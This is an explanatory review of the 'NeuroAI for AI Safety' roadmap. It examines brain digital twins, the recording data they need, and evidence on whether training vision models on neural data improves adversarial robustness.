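# Digital twins of the brain as a route to robust, human-like AI

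## What the roadmap proposes and why

A digital twin is a computer model that matches one real system closely enough for people to run trials on the model instead. Engineers use digital twins of jet engines, for example. In neuroscience, the real system is a brain or part of one. Researchers record from many neurons while an animal watches images or moves about, then train an artificial neural network to predict the neurons' activity. If the predictions hold up on new images, researchers can run experiments on the network in place of the animal and show it far more images than the animal could view.

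*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a technical roadmap of about a hundred pages from November 2024, makes the fullest case that such models could make AI safer. (NeuroAI means work that joins neuroscience and AI.) Patrick Mineault, Niccolò Zanichelli, Joanne Peng and eleven others assess seven ways neuroscience might help. The first two are to build digital twins, one kind for the senses and one for whole animals or people. The Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropy that funds research on longevity and the brain, released the roadmap, and the authors thank its founder, James Fickel, for his support.

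The roadmap is for neuroscientists who wonder what they could do about AI safety, safety researchers who may not have followed recent neuroscience, and funders. For each proposal, it sets technical criteria, estimates whether anyone could meet them and lists what is missing. It ends with projects that a national laboratory, a non-profit or a start-up could take on within seven years. It argues that better recordings and models would help neuroscience and medicine even if the benefit to AI safety turned out to be small. That makes the programme easier to fund, but it isn't evidence that the work would make AI safer.

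Some of the roadmap's authors have a stake in whether digital twins are feasible. Andreas Tolias, a neuroscientist at Stanford University, builds them and is senior author of an April 2025 study in *Nature* on a twin of the mouse visual cortex. The model learned from recordings of mice watching film clips and could then predict how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to new videos and images (Stanford, 2025). Tolias also leads the project that Stanford's *The Enigma Project* presents as a foundation model of the brain, with about a billion parameters. Amaranth put $30 million into Enigma, as Ashlee Vance reported for Bloomberg in the month the roadmap came out, and Fickel has also funded E11 Bio, the brain-mapping organisation of another author, Andrew Payne. So some of the people who judge digital twins feasible have projects funded by the same donor. This is common in a small field,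 and the authors are candid about weak points, but their optimism should be checked against outside work.

### Four kinds of brain model

Researchers often use "digital twin", "brain simulation" and "foundation model of the brain" as if they meant the same thing. Mineault and his co-authors separate four kinds of model:

- A *sensory digital twin* is a neural network trained to predict how an animal's sensory neurons respond to any stimulus. In the authors' notation it learns a function from the stimulus at each moment, i(t), to the state of the neurons, s(t). It may take the animal's eye position or pupil size as extra inputs, but its output is neural activity and nothing else.
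- An *embodied digital twin* is a simulation of a whole animal or person, learned from brain activity and behaviour and placed in a virtual body and environment. It has to reproduce a loop: the stimulus changes the brain, the brain moves the body, the movement changes the surroundings, and the surroundings supply the next stimulus.
- A *biophysically detailed model* starts from the parts. Its builders map the wiring of a nervous system (the connectome) and add equations for the electrical and chemical behaviour of the individual neurons. Most writing on "whole brain emulation" has had this kind of model in mind.
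- A *foundation model of neural activity* is a large model trained on many brain recordings, which researchers can then adapt to new animals, people or tasks. The recordings may come from single neurons, from electrodes on the scalp or from brain scanners.

These categories overlap, since an embodied twin may contain a sensory twin, and researchers often use a foundation model as a component of either. A more fundamental difference is between copying what a brain does and copying how it is wired. Both kinds of twin are top-down models, which means researchers train them to reproduce the brain's activity and behaviour but don't require their internal workings to match the brain's. This makes twins far cheaper to build than a wiring diagram, but it also means a twin can predict neural activity well while computing its predictions in a way no brain does.

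### The argument for sensory twins

The roadmap's case begins with two weaknesses in how AI systems perceive. The first is the adversarial example, an input changed so slightly that people hardly notice, but which a model misclassifies. In the roadmap's illustration, a standard image classifier confidently labels an imperceptibly altered photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which tiny change to each pixel will most increase the model's error. An attacker without the weights can submit many inputs and infer the model's weaknesses from its answers. Researchers have found similar weaknesses in large language models and in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human.

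The other weakness is in handling out-of-distribution inputs, which differ markedly from those a model was trained on and can arise without an attacker. A self-driving car trained on millions of ordinary journeys may never have encountered a child running into the road in a snowstorm while the traffic light is broken. People usually cope with such novelty because they recombine familiar parts, so someone who has never seen a pink elephant recognises one at once. Tolias, quoted by Stanford Medicine (2025), calls the ability to generalise robustly the "seed of intelligence". Training on vast amounts of internet data has eased the problem for AI, since fewer situations are then new to the model, but the roadmap argues that no dataset will cover every possible combination because the number grows exponentially.

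From there the argument for sensory twins runs in four steps:

1. The perception of current AI systems is brittle, and the known remedies are expensive. The most effective defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. When the roadmap appeared, the best models of this kind on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs, had needed about as much computation as GPT-3.5 and still fell short of people.
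2. Biological perception is robust. People and other animals recognise things in poor light, from odd angles and in places they have never been, and the small changes that fool a classifier do not fool them.
3. A sensory twin opens the biological system to unlimited experiments. In a living animal, researchers can record for a few hours and from a small share of the neurons. In the twin they can read every unit, run many copies at once and switch parts off at will.
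4. Researchers can then find out how the twin forms its robust representations, or copy those representations into an AI system without fully understanding them.

Parts of the third step are already routine. Neuroscientists have used sensory twins to study how the preferred stimuli of neurons in the visual cortex change with the animal's state, how these neurons combine a detail with its surroundings, and which changes to an image leave a neuron's response the same. The fourth step carries most of the risk. Its "understand" branch relies on mechanistic interpretability, a young science in which researchers try to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. The "copy" branch depends on robustness transferring from neurons to a model, and only experiments can show whether it does.

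### Why brains might be robust where networks are not

The roadmap's second step is based on the distinction between robust and non-robust features from machine-learning research. A feature here is any pattern in the input that helps predict the right answer. The outline of a dog's head is robust because it still indicates a dog when the lighting or background changes. A faint texture that happens to run through the training photographs of one breed is non-robust. It predicts the label just as well on pictures like those in the training set, but fails after a small disturbance to the image.

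Ordinary training rewards a network for accuracy on its training data, where robust and non-robust features work equally well. Since non-robust features are far more numerous, the network comes to rely on many of them. An attacker can then fool it just by disturbing faint patterns that people don't use and so don't notice. On this account, evolution shaped brains over a very long time and under harsher conditions. Animals whose vision failed whenever the light changed left fewer offspring, so brains came to favour robust features.

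This argument explains rather well why more data and larger models have helped less than developers hoped, but it is weaker as proof that brains are safe from attack. An adversarial example is, by definition, a change that people overlook, and the attacker computes it to fool a particular network. Nobody has had the weights of a human visual cortex to compute a similar attack on people. An accurate twin would supply something close to such weights, so researchers could test whether brains are robust by using the twin to find images that should fool the animal it models, then showing the animal those images.

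The authors also argue that people give instructions in terms of the world as they perceive it. Someone who tells a household robot to keep away from anything that looks fragile means anything that looks fragile to a person. A robot that sees differently may follow the instruction correctly in familiar rooms but misread it in an unfamiliar one. If it could simulate how a person would perceive the scene, it should make that mistake less often. This reasoning is sound, but perception is a small part of what such a robot would need. The authors themselves list an understanding of causes, context and social norms among the things machines lack, and a model of the visual cortex contains little of these. They call good models of the human senses a stepping stone, which seems about right.

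### Where twins fit among the problems of AI safety

The roadmap sorts its seven proposals using a scheme adapted from one that researchers at the AI company DeepMind published in 2018, which divides technical AI safety into three problems. Robustness means that a system keeps behaving safely when its inputs are unexpected or hostile. Specification means that the goal a system pursues matches what people want from it. Assurance means that people can inspect a system, check what it is doing and correct it while it runs.

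The roadmap lists sensory twins under robustness alone, even though the claim about misread instructions belongs to specification. The narrower classification is more defensible and gives the proposal a clear test, which is whether AI systems that draw on sensory twins withstand attacks and unfamiliar inputs better than the best systems built without them. Embodied twins appear under a separate label, "simulation", which is not one of the three problems. The hope is that a simulated person who behaves as people do might also have human caution, cooperation and common sense, and so help with all three problems. This is a broader claim and harder to test.

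### The objection that humans are not safe

People wage war, reason with systematic biases, fail to cooperate across social boundaries and favour those close to them. An AI system modelled on humans could inherit all of these flaws. Mineault and his co-authors raise this objection and accept most of it. They write that copying a whole brain would reproduce its flaws, and that choosing an exemplary person to copy (they suggest Gandhi) would not solve the problem, since even genetically identical twins can lead very different lives. They propose copying only selected properties. The first two they name are the robustness of human perception and the capacity for cooperation, including theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want.

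Selective copying works for sensory twins. A model of the visual cortex has no motives, and the worst it would copy from people is a susceptibility to some optical illusions, which might even help an AI system anticipate what people will see. Selective copying is harder for embodied twins, because they learn from the behaviour of a whole animal or person, and nobody yet knows how to record someone's caution without also recording their aggression. The authors concede that copying human motives could also bring in power-seeking, and they fall back on the more modest defence that such a simulation need only be safer than the other routes to general AI. That may be true, but it is a different argument from selective copying, and it depends on how dangerous one thinks the other routes are.

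### Who has taken up the idea

Funders have picked up parts of the programme. The closest match was the *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports speculative science. The institute asked for AI models fine-tuned to match brain activity, and for "lo-fi" emulations, which imitate how a brain functions without copying its full structure. It also invited work on the "digital twin space", such as cheaper data or better prediction of behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. Its staff wrote that AI models informed by neuroscience already show benefits for robustness and alignment. The roadmap is less confident, and describes the direct path from neural data to robust AI as "rather narrow".

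The Foresight Institute later announced that it was shifting the programme's focus. Its 2026 call for proposals, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, no longer lists brain-aligned AI models as a separate area. It still includes whole-brain emulation as a "promising alternative to misaligned AI", under the heading *AI-first science*. Applicants may propose detailed models or lo-fi ones that predict an organism's behaviour from behavioural and neural data. The lo-fi models come close to embodied twins. Grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000, far less than Amaranth's gift to Enigma.

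Related ideas have attracted larger commitments. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne, who also co-wrote the roadmap, make a separate case for mapping the brain's wiring. They estimate that a connectome once projected to cost a billion dollars could soon cost nearer $30 million. The Astera Institute has committed over $1 billion across ten years to AI with brain-inspired architectures, as its co-founder McCaleb (2026) announced in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*. Astera describes its goal as "safe, efficient and aligned" general AI, but its money is for building such a system, whereas Mineault and his co-authors looked for ways to improve safety without greatly raising capabilities.

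Work on digital twins has also moved into industry. Metamorphic, a start-up whose founding team includes people from Enigma, is recruiting researchers to train foundation models on continuous neural recordings, with the aim of making AI more efficient and flexible. In academia, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) have published a separate NeuroAI roadmap, in which they treat embodied twins as a research platform and put a twin of the human brain about twenty years away.

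## Building a sensory twin and the recordings it needs

Most sensory twins so far model vision in mice or macaque monkeys. Researchers have also built a few for hearing in rats and ferrets, and for the sense of limb position in macaques, but vision has by far the most data. The two areas that matter most here are V1, the first stage of the visual cortex, which responds mainly to edges at particular places and angles, and V4, a middle stage, which responds to more complex shapes and textures.

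### From film clips to a trained network

In the mouse experiments, researchers start by showing photographs or film clips to a mouse that runs on a wheel with its head held still. The films included *Mad Max*, according to Weiler in *Building AI simulations of the human brain*. While the mouse watches, the researchers record from its visual cortex with either electrophysiology or calcium imaging. Electrophysiology picks up the electrical spikes of individual neurons through fine electrodes. Calcium imaging uses mice whose neurons make a protein that glows when the cell is active, so a microscope can film thousands of cells at once through a small window in the skull. Imaging records many more neurons, but it captures only about 6 to 14 frames a second, so electrodes give more precise timing.

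*A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, for example, used imaging data from 29,608 V1 neurons in six mice. The mice saw between 32,440 and 52,868 natural images at 7.5 a second, which takes one to two hours. The held-out test set consisted of 500 of the images, each repeated ten times.

The network that learns from such recordings has two main parts. The *core*, which all the modelled neurons share, turns each image or clip into a set of features. Each neuron also has its own *readout*, a small set of weights that combines those features into a prediction of how strongly the neuron will respond. In the mouse twin that Tolias's group describes in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025), each readout consists of one position in the visual field and 512 weights.

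This division greatly reduces the data needed. A recording of one neuron is far too short to teach a network how to process images, but thousands of neurons together can train one core, and each neuron then needs only its own weights. Some teams train the core from scratch on neural responses, while others start from a network that already recognises images. The macaque V1 twin in *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses the first layer of ConvNeXt, an image-recognition network, fine-tuned on recorded responses. For years the field had little choice but to borrow networks in this way because, as Stanford neuroscientist Dan Yamins told Weiler, researchers had nowhere near enough brain data to train on it directly.

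A mouse's response to an image also depends on where it is looking and how alert it is. Wang and colleagues track the eye with a camera and use ray tracing to map the screen onto the retina. A second small network takes in running speed and pupil size, which changes with arousal. These additions help surprisingly little. Leaving out the retinal mapping lowered accuracy by 2.3%, and leaving out the network for running speed and pupil size lowered it by 2.8%.

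Training adjusts the core and readouts together to bring the predictions closer to the recordings. The usual measure of error is the Poisson loss, the sum of r − y log r over all neurons and moments, where y is a recorded response and r the predicted one. A miss of a given size counts for less on a strong response than on a weak one, which suits neurons because their responses vary more when they fire faster. Using the Poisson loss instead of ordinary squared error improved the same model's performance by 9.6%, a larger gain than eye tracking gave. The researchers then test the network on images or films kept out of training.

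### Scoring the predictions

A neuron never responds to the same picture in quite the same way twice, so even a perfect model could not predict every response. By repeating the test images, researchers can estimate how much of the variation is noise. The fraction of explainable variance explained, or FEVE, then scores the model only on the rest:

FEVE = 1 − (mean squared error − noise variance) / (total variance − noise variance)

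Suppose a neuron's responses have a variance of 10, of which 6 is noise that no model could explain. A model with a mean squared error of 7 fails to explain 1 of the remaining 4, so its fraction of explainable variance explained (FEVE) is 0.75, where a perfect model would score 1. The same model explains only 30% of the total variance.

An average FEVE also depends on which neurons a team includes. The minimodel team analysed only the 14,504 of 29,608 neurons that responded reliably to the repeated images. This is standard and sensible, because nobody can score a model on a neuron that shows no repeatable response. But it means that a twin with an average FEVE of 80% may cover only half of the recorded neurons.

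### How many hours one neuron takes

To estimate how much recording a good twin needs, Mineault and colleagues gathered results from ten studies of mouse and macaque vision, converted them to FEVE and plotted them against recording time. In each area the points roughly followed one kind of curve:

FEVE = σ(a log t + c)

Here t is the recording time, a sets how steeply accuracy climbs and c shifts the curve sideways. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), is S-shaped and rises from 0 to 1. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, doubling the recording from one hour to two moves a model as far along the curve as doubling it from ten hours to twenty.

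They then extended the curves and estimated that reaching an average FEVE of 80% would take about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4. A session with Neuropixels, a widely used type of high-density electrode, lasts three to four hours at most. Macaque V1 therefore fits into a single session, whereas V4 would need electrodes that stay in the brain, or imaging that lets researchers find the same cells again over several days. Choosing the most informative images while the experiment runs could shorten all three times.

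Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are rough. All but one of the studies with usable scaling data showed still images, so the recording times may not hold for video. The studies differed in their stimuli and data processing, and some reported correlations, which had to be squared to approximate FEVE. Most importantly, the test images resembled the training images, which is the easiest case for any model. The 80% mark is only a convenient target, and nobody has shown that reaching it makes a twin robust. Still, the estimates make it plausible that a good model of a V1 neuron requires hours of recording rather than months.

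The shape of the curve has a simple explanation, at least in an idealised case. Suppose the core is already right and researchers only have to estimate M readout weights from N noisy observations. If s is the noise variance relative to the signal, linear regression gives approximately

FEVE = N / (N + M·s)

When N equals M·s, the model explains half of the explainable variance, and with four times as much data it explains 80%. Doubling the number of weights or the noise doubles the data needed, which is why builders try to keep readouts small. The formula is the same S-shaped curve with a slope a of exactly 1.

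### Why a wrong core caps accuracy

A readout can only weigh and add up the features that the core supplies. Mineault and colleagues give the example of a V1 neuron that responds to an edge even when the edge moves slightly. If the core passes on nothing but the brightness of each pixel, no weighted sum of those values will reproduce this tolerance, however long the recording. The missing part of the response then looks like extra noise, which also slows the learning of the weights that could be right. In their simulations, both effects fit the formula

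FEVE = R²core × σ(a log t + b log R²core + c)

where R²core is the share of the response that the core could explain with unlimited data. More recording pushes the second factor towards 1, but the first remains as a ceiling.

The remedy is to train the core on more data too. Mineault and his co-authors assumed that the ceiling follows its own sigmoid, which depends on recording time multiplied by the number of neurons rather than on time alone. They tested this on published mouse V1 results from Konstantin-Klemens Lurz and colleagues, and the curves fit closely. The slope was 1.13 for the readout but only 0.15 for the core.

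The roadmap reports these slopes but doesn't convert them into amounts of data. Going from 50% to 80% on a sigmoid means moving ln 4, or about 1.39, along the horizontal axis. For the readout term, that takes e^(1.39/1.13), or about 3.4, times as much data. Raising the core's ceiling by the same amount takes e^(1.39/0.15), or about 10,000, times as much. These figures assume natural logarithms. The roadmap doesn't name the base, but its regression formula holds only for natural logarithms and gives a slope close to the fitted 1.13.

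The two factors also multiply, so a twin that reached 80% on each would have a FEVE of 64%. Reaching 80% overall would take about 90% on each.

The factor of 10,000 shouldn't be taken literally, because it comes from a five-parameter fit to one group's data and no one has tested the curve over anything like that range. It is also more achievable than it sounds. It applies to recording time multiplied by the number of neurons, so recording a hundred times as many neurons, each for a hundred times as long, would be enough, and researchers can pool data from many animals to get there. The slopes do show that any single laboratory can collect enough data for a readout, but a good core needs many recordings combined.

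### One core for many mice

Wang and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice. They trained a shared core on eight of the mice, using more than 900 minutes of responses to natural films from about 66,000 neurons. They then froze the core and used it in models of four new mice, fitting only the readouts and the small networks for gaze and alertness. For comparison, they also trained a complete model from scratch on each new mouse.

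The score is a normalised correlation, which is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses divided by the highest value possible given the noise. On new films, the models with the shared core passed a median of 0.65 with under 30 minutes of recording per mouse, while the models trained from scratch needed over 60 minutes. The models with the shared core also did better on kinds of stimulus that neither group had seen in training, including still photographs, flashing dots, noise patterns and drifting stripes.

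The roadmap summarises this result as 16 minutes of recording matching 76, the length of the longest recordings in the comparison. In the paper, the 16-minute figure applies to one of the new stimuli, small patches of drifting stripes. The shared core passed 0.55 on that test with 16 minutes of recording, while the individual models needed more than an hour. The shared core therefore reduced the recording time needed roughly fourfold on that test and about twofold on ordinary film.

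The model also reproduced some textbook measurements without training on the patterns used to make them. Neurons in V1 often respond most to edges at one angle, and for the most strongly tuned 11% of neurons, the twin's predicted angle differed from the measured one by a median of 4 degrees. The readout weights also carried some information about anatomy, since a simple classifier using only those weights identified which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to with 68% accuracy, against 25% by chance.

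These are impressive results for an animal that the network had little data from, but they fall short of the roadmap's target. Squaring the correlations, as Mineault and his co-authors did for other studies, converts 0.65 to a FEVE of about 42%, and a FEVE of 80% would need a correlation near 0.89. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026), which examined the model's inner workings, put its ceiling near 0.70. Responses to film are harder to predict than responses to still images, so the comparison is a little unfair to the model, but it still suggests that even the best-known twin leaves about half of the explainable response unexplained.

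### What more data has brought

*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of scaling so far. The work again comes from Tolias's circle, with money from Fickel's Enigma fund. The team combined 323 recording sessions from 73 mice, covering over 2.3 million neurons, and trained models with 1 million to 300 million parameters. The models could predict neural activity from film, the animal's behaviour, earlier activity, other neurons, or combinations of these.

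Making the models larger helped up to about 80 million parameters and hardly at all after that, while adding data helped throughout. Developers of language models gain most by enlarging the model because text is so plentiful, but here the shortage of recordings limited performance. This agrees with the roadmap's view that the core needs the most data.

More data brought steady but small gains. With 8 sessions, a model of 5 million parameters predicted neurons' activity from film and the activity of their neighbours with a correlation of 0.27. With all 323 sessions, about forty times as many, the same model reached 0.35. The scores are low partly because the team did not correct for noise. Willeke and colleagues call the extra gains modest and note that 60,000 neurons from eight mice already give high accuracy, probably because many neurons carry overlapping information. By analogy with language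 models, they hope that larger datasets might unlock new abilities, but their curves do not yet show such a jump.

More varied recordings may also help more than extra hours of the same kind. The researchers suspect that their films were not varied enough, which would explain why the larger models gained less on the tasks that included film. *iBrain* (2026) provides similar evidence from a different kind of model, one that works backwards from neural activity. As the model's training data increased from 500 to 7,160 hours of recordings, its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 0.882 to 0.914, but the improvement slowed after 2,000 hours. Its developers suggest that recordings from the same subject and session repeat much of the same information, so new subjects and tasks might add more than extra hours.

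### How fast recordings are growing

If a good core needs far more data, progress depends on how quickly neuroscientists can record it. Mineault and colleagues fitted a trend to the number of neurons recorded at once in 151 papers that were at or near the record for their time. Since 1990 the number has doubled every 5.2 years in electrophysiology and every 1.6 years in calcium imaging. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) puts the current limits at several thousand neurons with electrodes and about one million in the mouse cortex with imaging. If the trends in Mineault and colleagues' roadmap continue, recordings of 10,000 neurons with electrodes will be common by 2035, and imaging will reach 10 million.

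Neuron counts somewhat overstate the value of imaging, because a model may learn less from a blurred or noisy signal from a million cells than from a clean signal from fewer. As imaging comes closer to covering whole brains, Mineault and his co-authors expect progress to come more from cleaner signals than from additional cells. Neither trend helps much with human twins, most of which rely on brain scans because researchers seldom record from the human visual cortex with electrodes.

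In the roadmap, Mineault and his co-authors concede that this growth is "dwarfed by the pace of progress in AI", where the computation used for training has doubled every 6 to 10 months. A ten-thousandfold increase takes a little over 13 doublings. At those rates, training computation would grow that much in about 7 to 11 years, while the number of neurons per recording would take about 21 years with imaging and 69 with electrodes. Pooling more animals and recording for longer would shorten the wait for a good core. Mineault and his co-authors also think that a well-funded, coordinated effort could cut the doubling time for electrodes to two years, which would reduce the 69 years to about 27.

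## Whether robustness carries over from neurons to AI

A digital twin that accurately predicts how neurons respond makes AI safer only if some of the animal's robustness passes to an AI system. Most tests of this so far use neural data augmentation, in which an AI model, usually an image classifier, learns to match recorded brain responses while it learns the correct labels, so that its internal representations come to resemble the brain's.

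### How a classifier learns from a mouse

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, developed one version of the method in mice. Tolias was the senior author. They worked in four steps:

1. Mice looked at 5,100 greyscale photographs while the researchers recorded about 8,000 neurons in V1.
2. The researchers trained a small sensory twin on the recordings and used its predictions in place of the noisy responses.
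3. For each pair of photographs, they calculated how similar the predicted responses were. The responses to one photograph form a vector with one entry per neuron, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors.
4. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, to classify a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. Between batches of labelled images, the network processed pairs of the photographs that the mice had seen, and the training penalised it when its own features gave a different similarity.

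The total training loss is

L = L_task + α · L_similarity

where L_task measures errors in the labels, L_similarity measures disagreement with the mouse, and α sets how much the mouse counts. The network doesn't have to predict any single neuron. It only has to treat two images as alike when the mouse's visual cortex does.

Under the heaviest random noise, the network trained with mouse data classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for the same network trained without that data. Its resistance to deliberate attack improved much less. Li and colleagues searched for the smallest change to each image that would alter the network's answer, measuring brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With mouse data, the median change needed rose from 0.0025 to 0.0034 per pixel. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of grey, so a change of less than one level per pixel was still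 enough to make the network fail on half the images. The median for a network with adversarial training was 0.029, more than eight times as high.

### The gains in four studies

Mineault and colleagues' roadmap presents this result alongside three macaque studies. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, trained a network to classify images and to predict V1 responses from its early layers. Another group matched a network's features to activity in IT, the last stage of the visual cortex. A third placed a fixed model of V1 in front of ordinary networks. The table gives each gain over the same network without the brain-based component. The figures for IT and the fixed V1 model come from the roadmap.

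| Brain data | Network | Test | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse V1, about 8,000 neurons (Li and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | Random noise | 22.5 points |
| Macaque V1, 102 neurons, fixed front end | ResNet-50 | Strong adversarial attack | 37.1 points |
| Macaque V1, 458 neurons (Safarani and colleagues) | VGG-19 | 14 kinds of image corruption | 18% in relative terms |
| Macaque IT, 188 neurons | CORnet-S | Very weak adversarial attack | 20.9 points |

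The tests differ too much to rank these gains. The attack in the IT study could change each pixel by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level. The gain was 11.1 points on photographs of an unfamiliar kind, with twice that limit.

In their V1 study, Safarani and colleagues tested the network on ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise rather than adversarial attacks. A relative gain of 18% would raise the share of corrupted images a network recognises from, for example, 20% to 23.6%. (The roadmap lists a gain of 9.0%, apparently the relative gain when the network learned from the raw recordings.) The network improved on nine of the 14 corruptions, but not on the weather group as a whole. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 49.3% to 46.3%.

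The largest gain came from the fixed front end, the method least like neural data augmentation. Its designers built known properties of V1 into the network by hand, so training did not have to match any recordings. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) extends this approach by simulating visual processing before signals reach the cortex. The Champalimaud Foundation's *Building an AI that “sees” like we do* (2025) describes EVNets, another family of networks modelled on early vision. This work supports the idea that AI developers can learn from brains, but it gives them little reason to pay for large recordings.

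### What the neurons contribute

Extra training targets can make a network more robust even when they carry no information about the brain. Li and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the mouse similarities so that they no longer matched the right pairs of images. Training on the correct similarities increased the size of the changes the network withstood from 0.0025 to 0.0034. Training on the shuffled ones increased it to 0.0030, more than half of that improvement. On random noise, the correct similarities did much better than the shuffled ones, so the mouse data contributed something there.

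The mouse data may not have been necessary. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found that the twin's similarity values for pairs of images closely followed the images' pixel-by-pixel similarity (correlation 0.83). They kept Li and colleagues' training method but replaced the mouse values with a crude rule that counted pairs with a pixel similarity above 0.8 as alike, pairs below −0.8 as opposites, and all others as unrelated. The resulting network matched the mouse-trained one against random noise and two types of attack. Both networks failed against another attack, SimBA.

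Attias and colleagues found that their method made the network rely more on broad patterns of light and dark and less on fine detail, which many adversarial attacks change. Other researchers had found the same shift in networks trained on mouse data, and it is probably most of what those networks learned from mouse V1. However, Attias and colleagues tested only attacks that did not require access to the network's weights. V1 is also the part of the cortex where responses stay closest to the pixels, so a rule based on pixels would be less likely to replace recordings from IT.

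The macaque results are also harder to attribute to simpler causes. Safarani and colleagues reconstructed images from their network's features and compared them with images filtered to have the same mix of coarse and fine detail. The reconstructions had less noise and stronger edges than the filtered images, so a preference for coarse detail could not fully explain the results. Their shuffled control scored 98% of the baseline, so it gave no benefit.

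*On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (Nassar, Sokol and colleagues, 2020) tests another possible explanation. When researchers rank the independent patterns of activity in mouse V1 by how much of the variation they account for, the nth pattern accounts for roughly 1/n as much as the first. If the contributions fell more slowly, fine details would take up more of the response, and a tiny change in the image could alter the response greatly. Nassar and colleagues imposed the 1/n decline on artificial networks, which then resisted attacks better. If this single statistical property accounts for much of the benefit, developers could copy it without training on recordings. Mineault and colleagues write that no current theory explains why neural data augmentation works.

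### A simulated brain without noise

Recordings contain only responses to clean images, so it is unclear why training on them should help a network handle altered images. Mineault and colleagues examined this in simulations where one network, the teacher, stood in for the brain. They first made the teacher robust through adversarial training. A second network, the student, then learned either from the teacher's labels alone or from the labels and the teacher's internal activity on clean images. In the second case, as in the mouse experiment, the student had to reproduce which inputs the teacher represented as similar.

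The first simulations used MNIST-1D, a synthetic dataset small enough for the researchers to train many networks quickly. With the smallest amount of training data, the students' accuracy under attack was:

- 45% when they learned from labels alone;
- 62% when they also matched the teacher's internal activity;
- 68% when they had adversarial training instead.

By copying the teacher's activity, the student therefore gained robustness without seeing any adversarial examples. The paper attributes this to the student having to follow the teacher's strategy as well as its answers. But adversarial training worked better, and combining the two methods added at most about one point. Even one point could be valuable, because the paper estimates that gaining it by scaling up adversarial training would take about twice the computation.

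In some ways these simulations are a best case for neural data. The teacher was robust by design, the student could copy all three of its convolutional layers, and the teacher could supply unlimited data. A brain offers none of these advantages. If copying such a teacher still gives less robustness than adversarial training, copying a sample of real neurons is unlikely to give more.

When the experiment was repeated on CIFAR-10 with noise added to the teacher's activity, the gain shrank as the noise grew and eventually disappeared. Real neurons are very noisy, so this result suggests a practical use for sensory twins. A twin learns the repeatable part of each neuron's response, so its predictions can serve as a cleaned version of the recordings.

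Two of the animal experiments support this use, since training on the twin's predictions worked better than training on the recorded responses. Li and colleagues did not get the same improvement when they trained on raw mouse recordings. Safarani and colleagues measured robustness at 109% of the baseline with real responses and 118% with predicted ones. Noise may not explain the whole difference, because the twin could also predict responses to all 100,000 images in the classification training set, whereas the monkeys had seen about 24,000 other images.

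### The rival method

Adversarial training uses no brain data. It takes a lot of computation because an algorithm has to search for a separate attack on every training image and change the attacks as the network improves. In 2024 Mineault and colleagues cited a forecast that reaching human-level robustness on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would take several orders of magnitude more computation than training GPT-4.

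Most studies of neural data augmentation report improvements only over networks with no defence, which Mineault and colleagues regard as the main gap in the evidence. In Li and colleagues' paper, adversarial training did much better than the neural method, and Attias and colleagues also found that their method fell short of specialised defences. For this reason, the roadmap describes only a narrow direct path from neural data to robust AI.

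Brain data could still have an advantage against problems that developers did not foresee. Adversarial training protects best against the kind of change used in training. Li and colleagues note that a network trained to resist small changes to every pixel can do much worse when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot. Safarani and colleagues similarly argue that developers cannot anticipate every form of image corruption from bad weather, blur and camera faults. Their network's uneven results show that the monkey data did not provide general protection either. Even so, neural data have the best chance of adding something against unforeseen problems, and the most informative studies would compare them with adversarial training on unfamiliar kinds of change.

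### How robust biological vision is

The digital-twin approach assumes that brains are robust in the relevant sense. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex and built a model that predicted the responses. They then used the model to design small image changes that should alter a site's activity as much as possible, showed the monkey the altered images, and retrained the model on the results. They repeated this process over six days.

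The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the units of a standard network, but slightly more sensitive than the units of two adversarially trained networks. The true gap between the sites and the adversarially trained networks is probably larger, because the researchers had full access to the artificial networks but only an approximate model of the monkey's brain. As that model improved between the second day and the sixth, the effect of its smallest attacks grew 2.7-fold.

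Some of the changes were nearly invisible. The smallest altered the image less in total than turning one pixel from black to white would. When people were asked whether an image had changed, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With larger changes, the researchers made sites respond more strongly to images from their least preferred categories than they normally did to images from their most preferred ones. For example, a site that preferred pressure gauges responded strongly to altered pictures of dogs.

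Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, accepted the measurements but rejected the suggestion that primate vision might be fragile. A system can be robust even if its parts are not, since later stages may combine signals from many neurons and cancel the errors of a few. They assumed that the monkey still saw a dog. That is plausible, but Guo and colleagues did not test it. The monkey only had to keep its eyes still, and the human volunteers had only to say whether two images were identical.

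Experiments on human judgement don't settle the matter either. In a 2018 study by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, altered images misled people who saw them briefly and had to choose between three categories. Guo and colleagues point out that those changes were nearly 50 times as large as the smallest ones they used themselves. A change less than half as large as Elsayed's would be enough to fool people by pasting another object into the picture. A decisive test would use changes as small as those in the monkey experiment and have people or animals report what they see.

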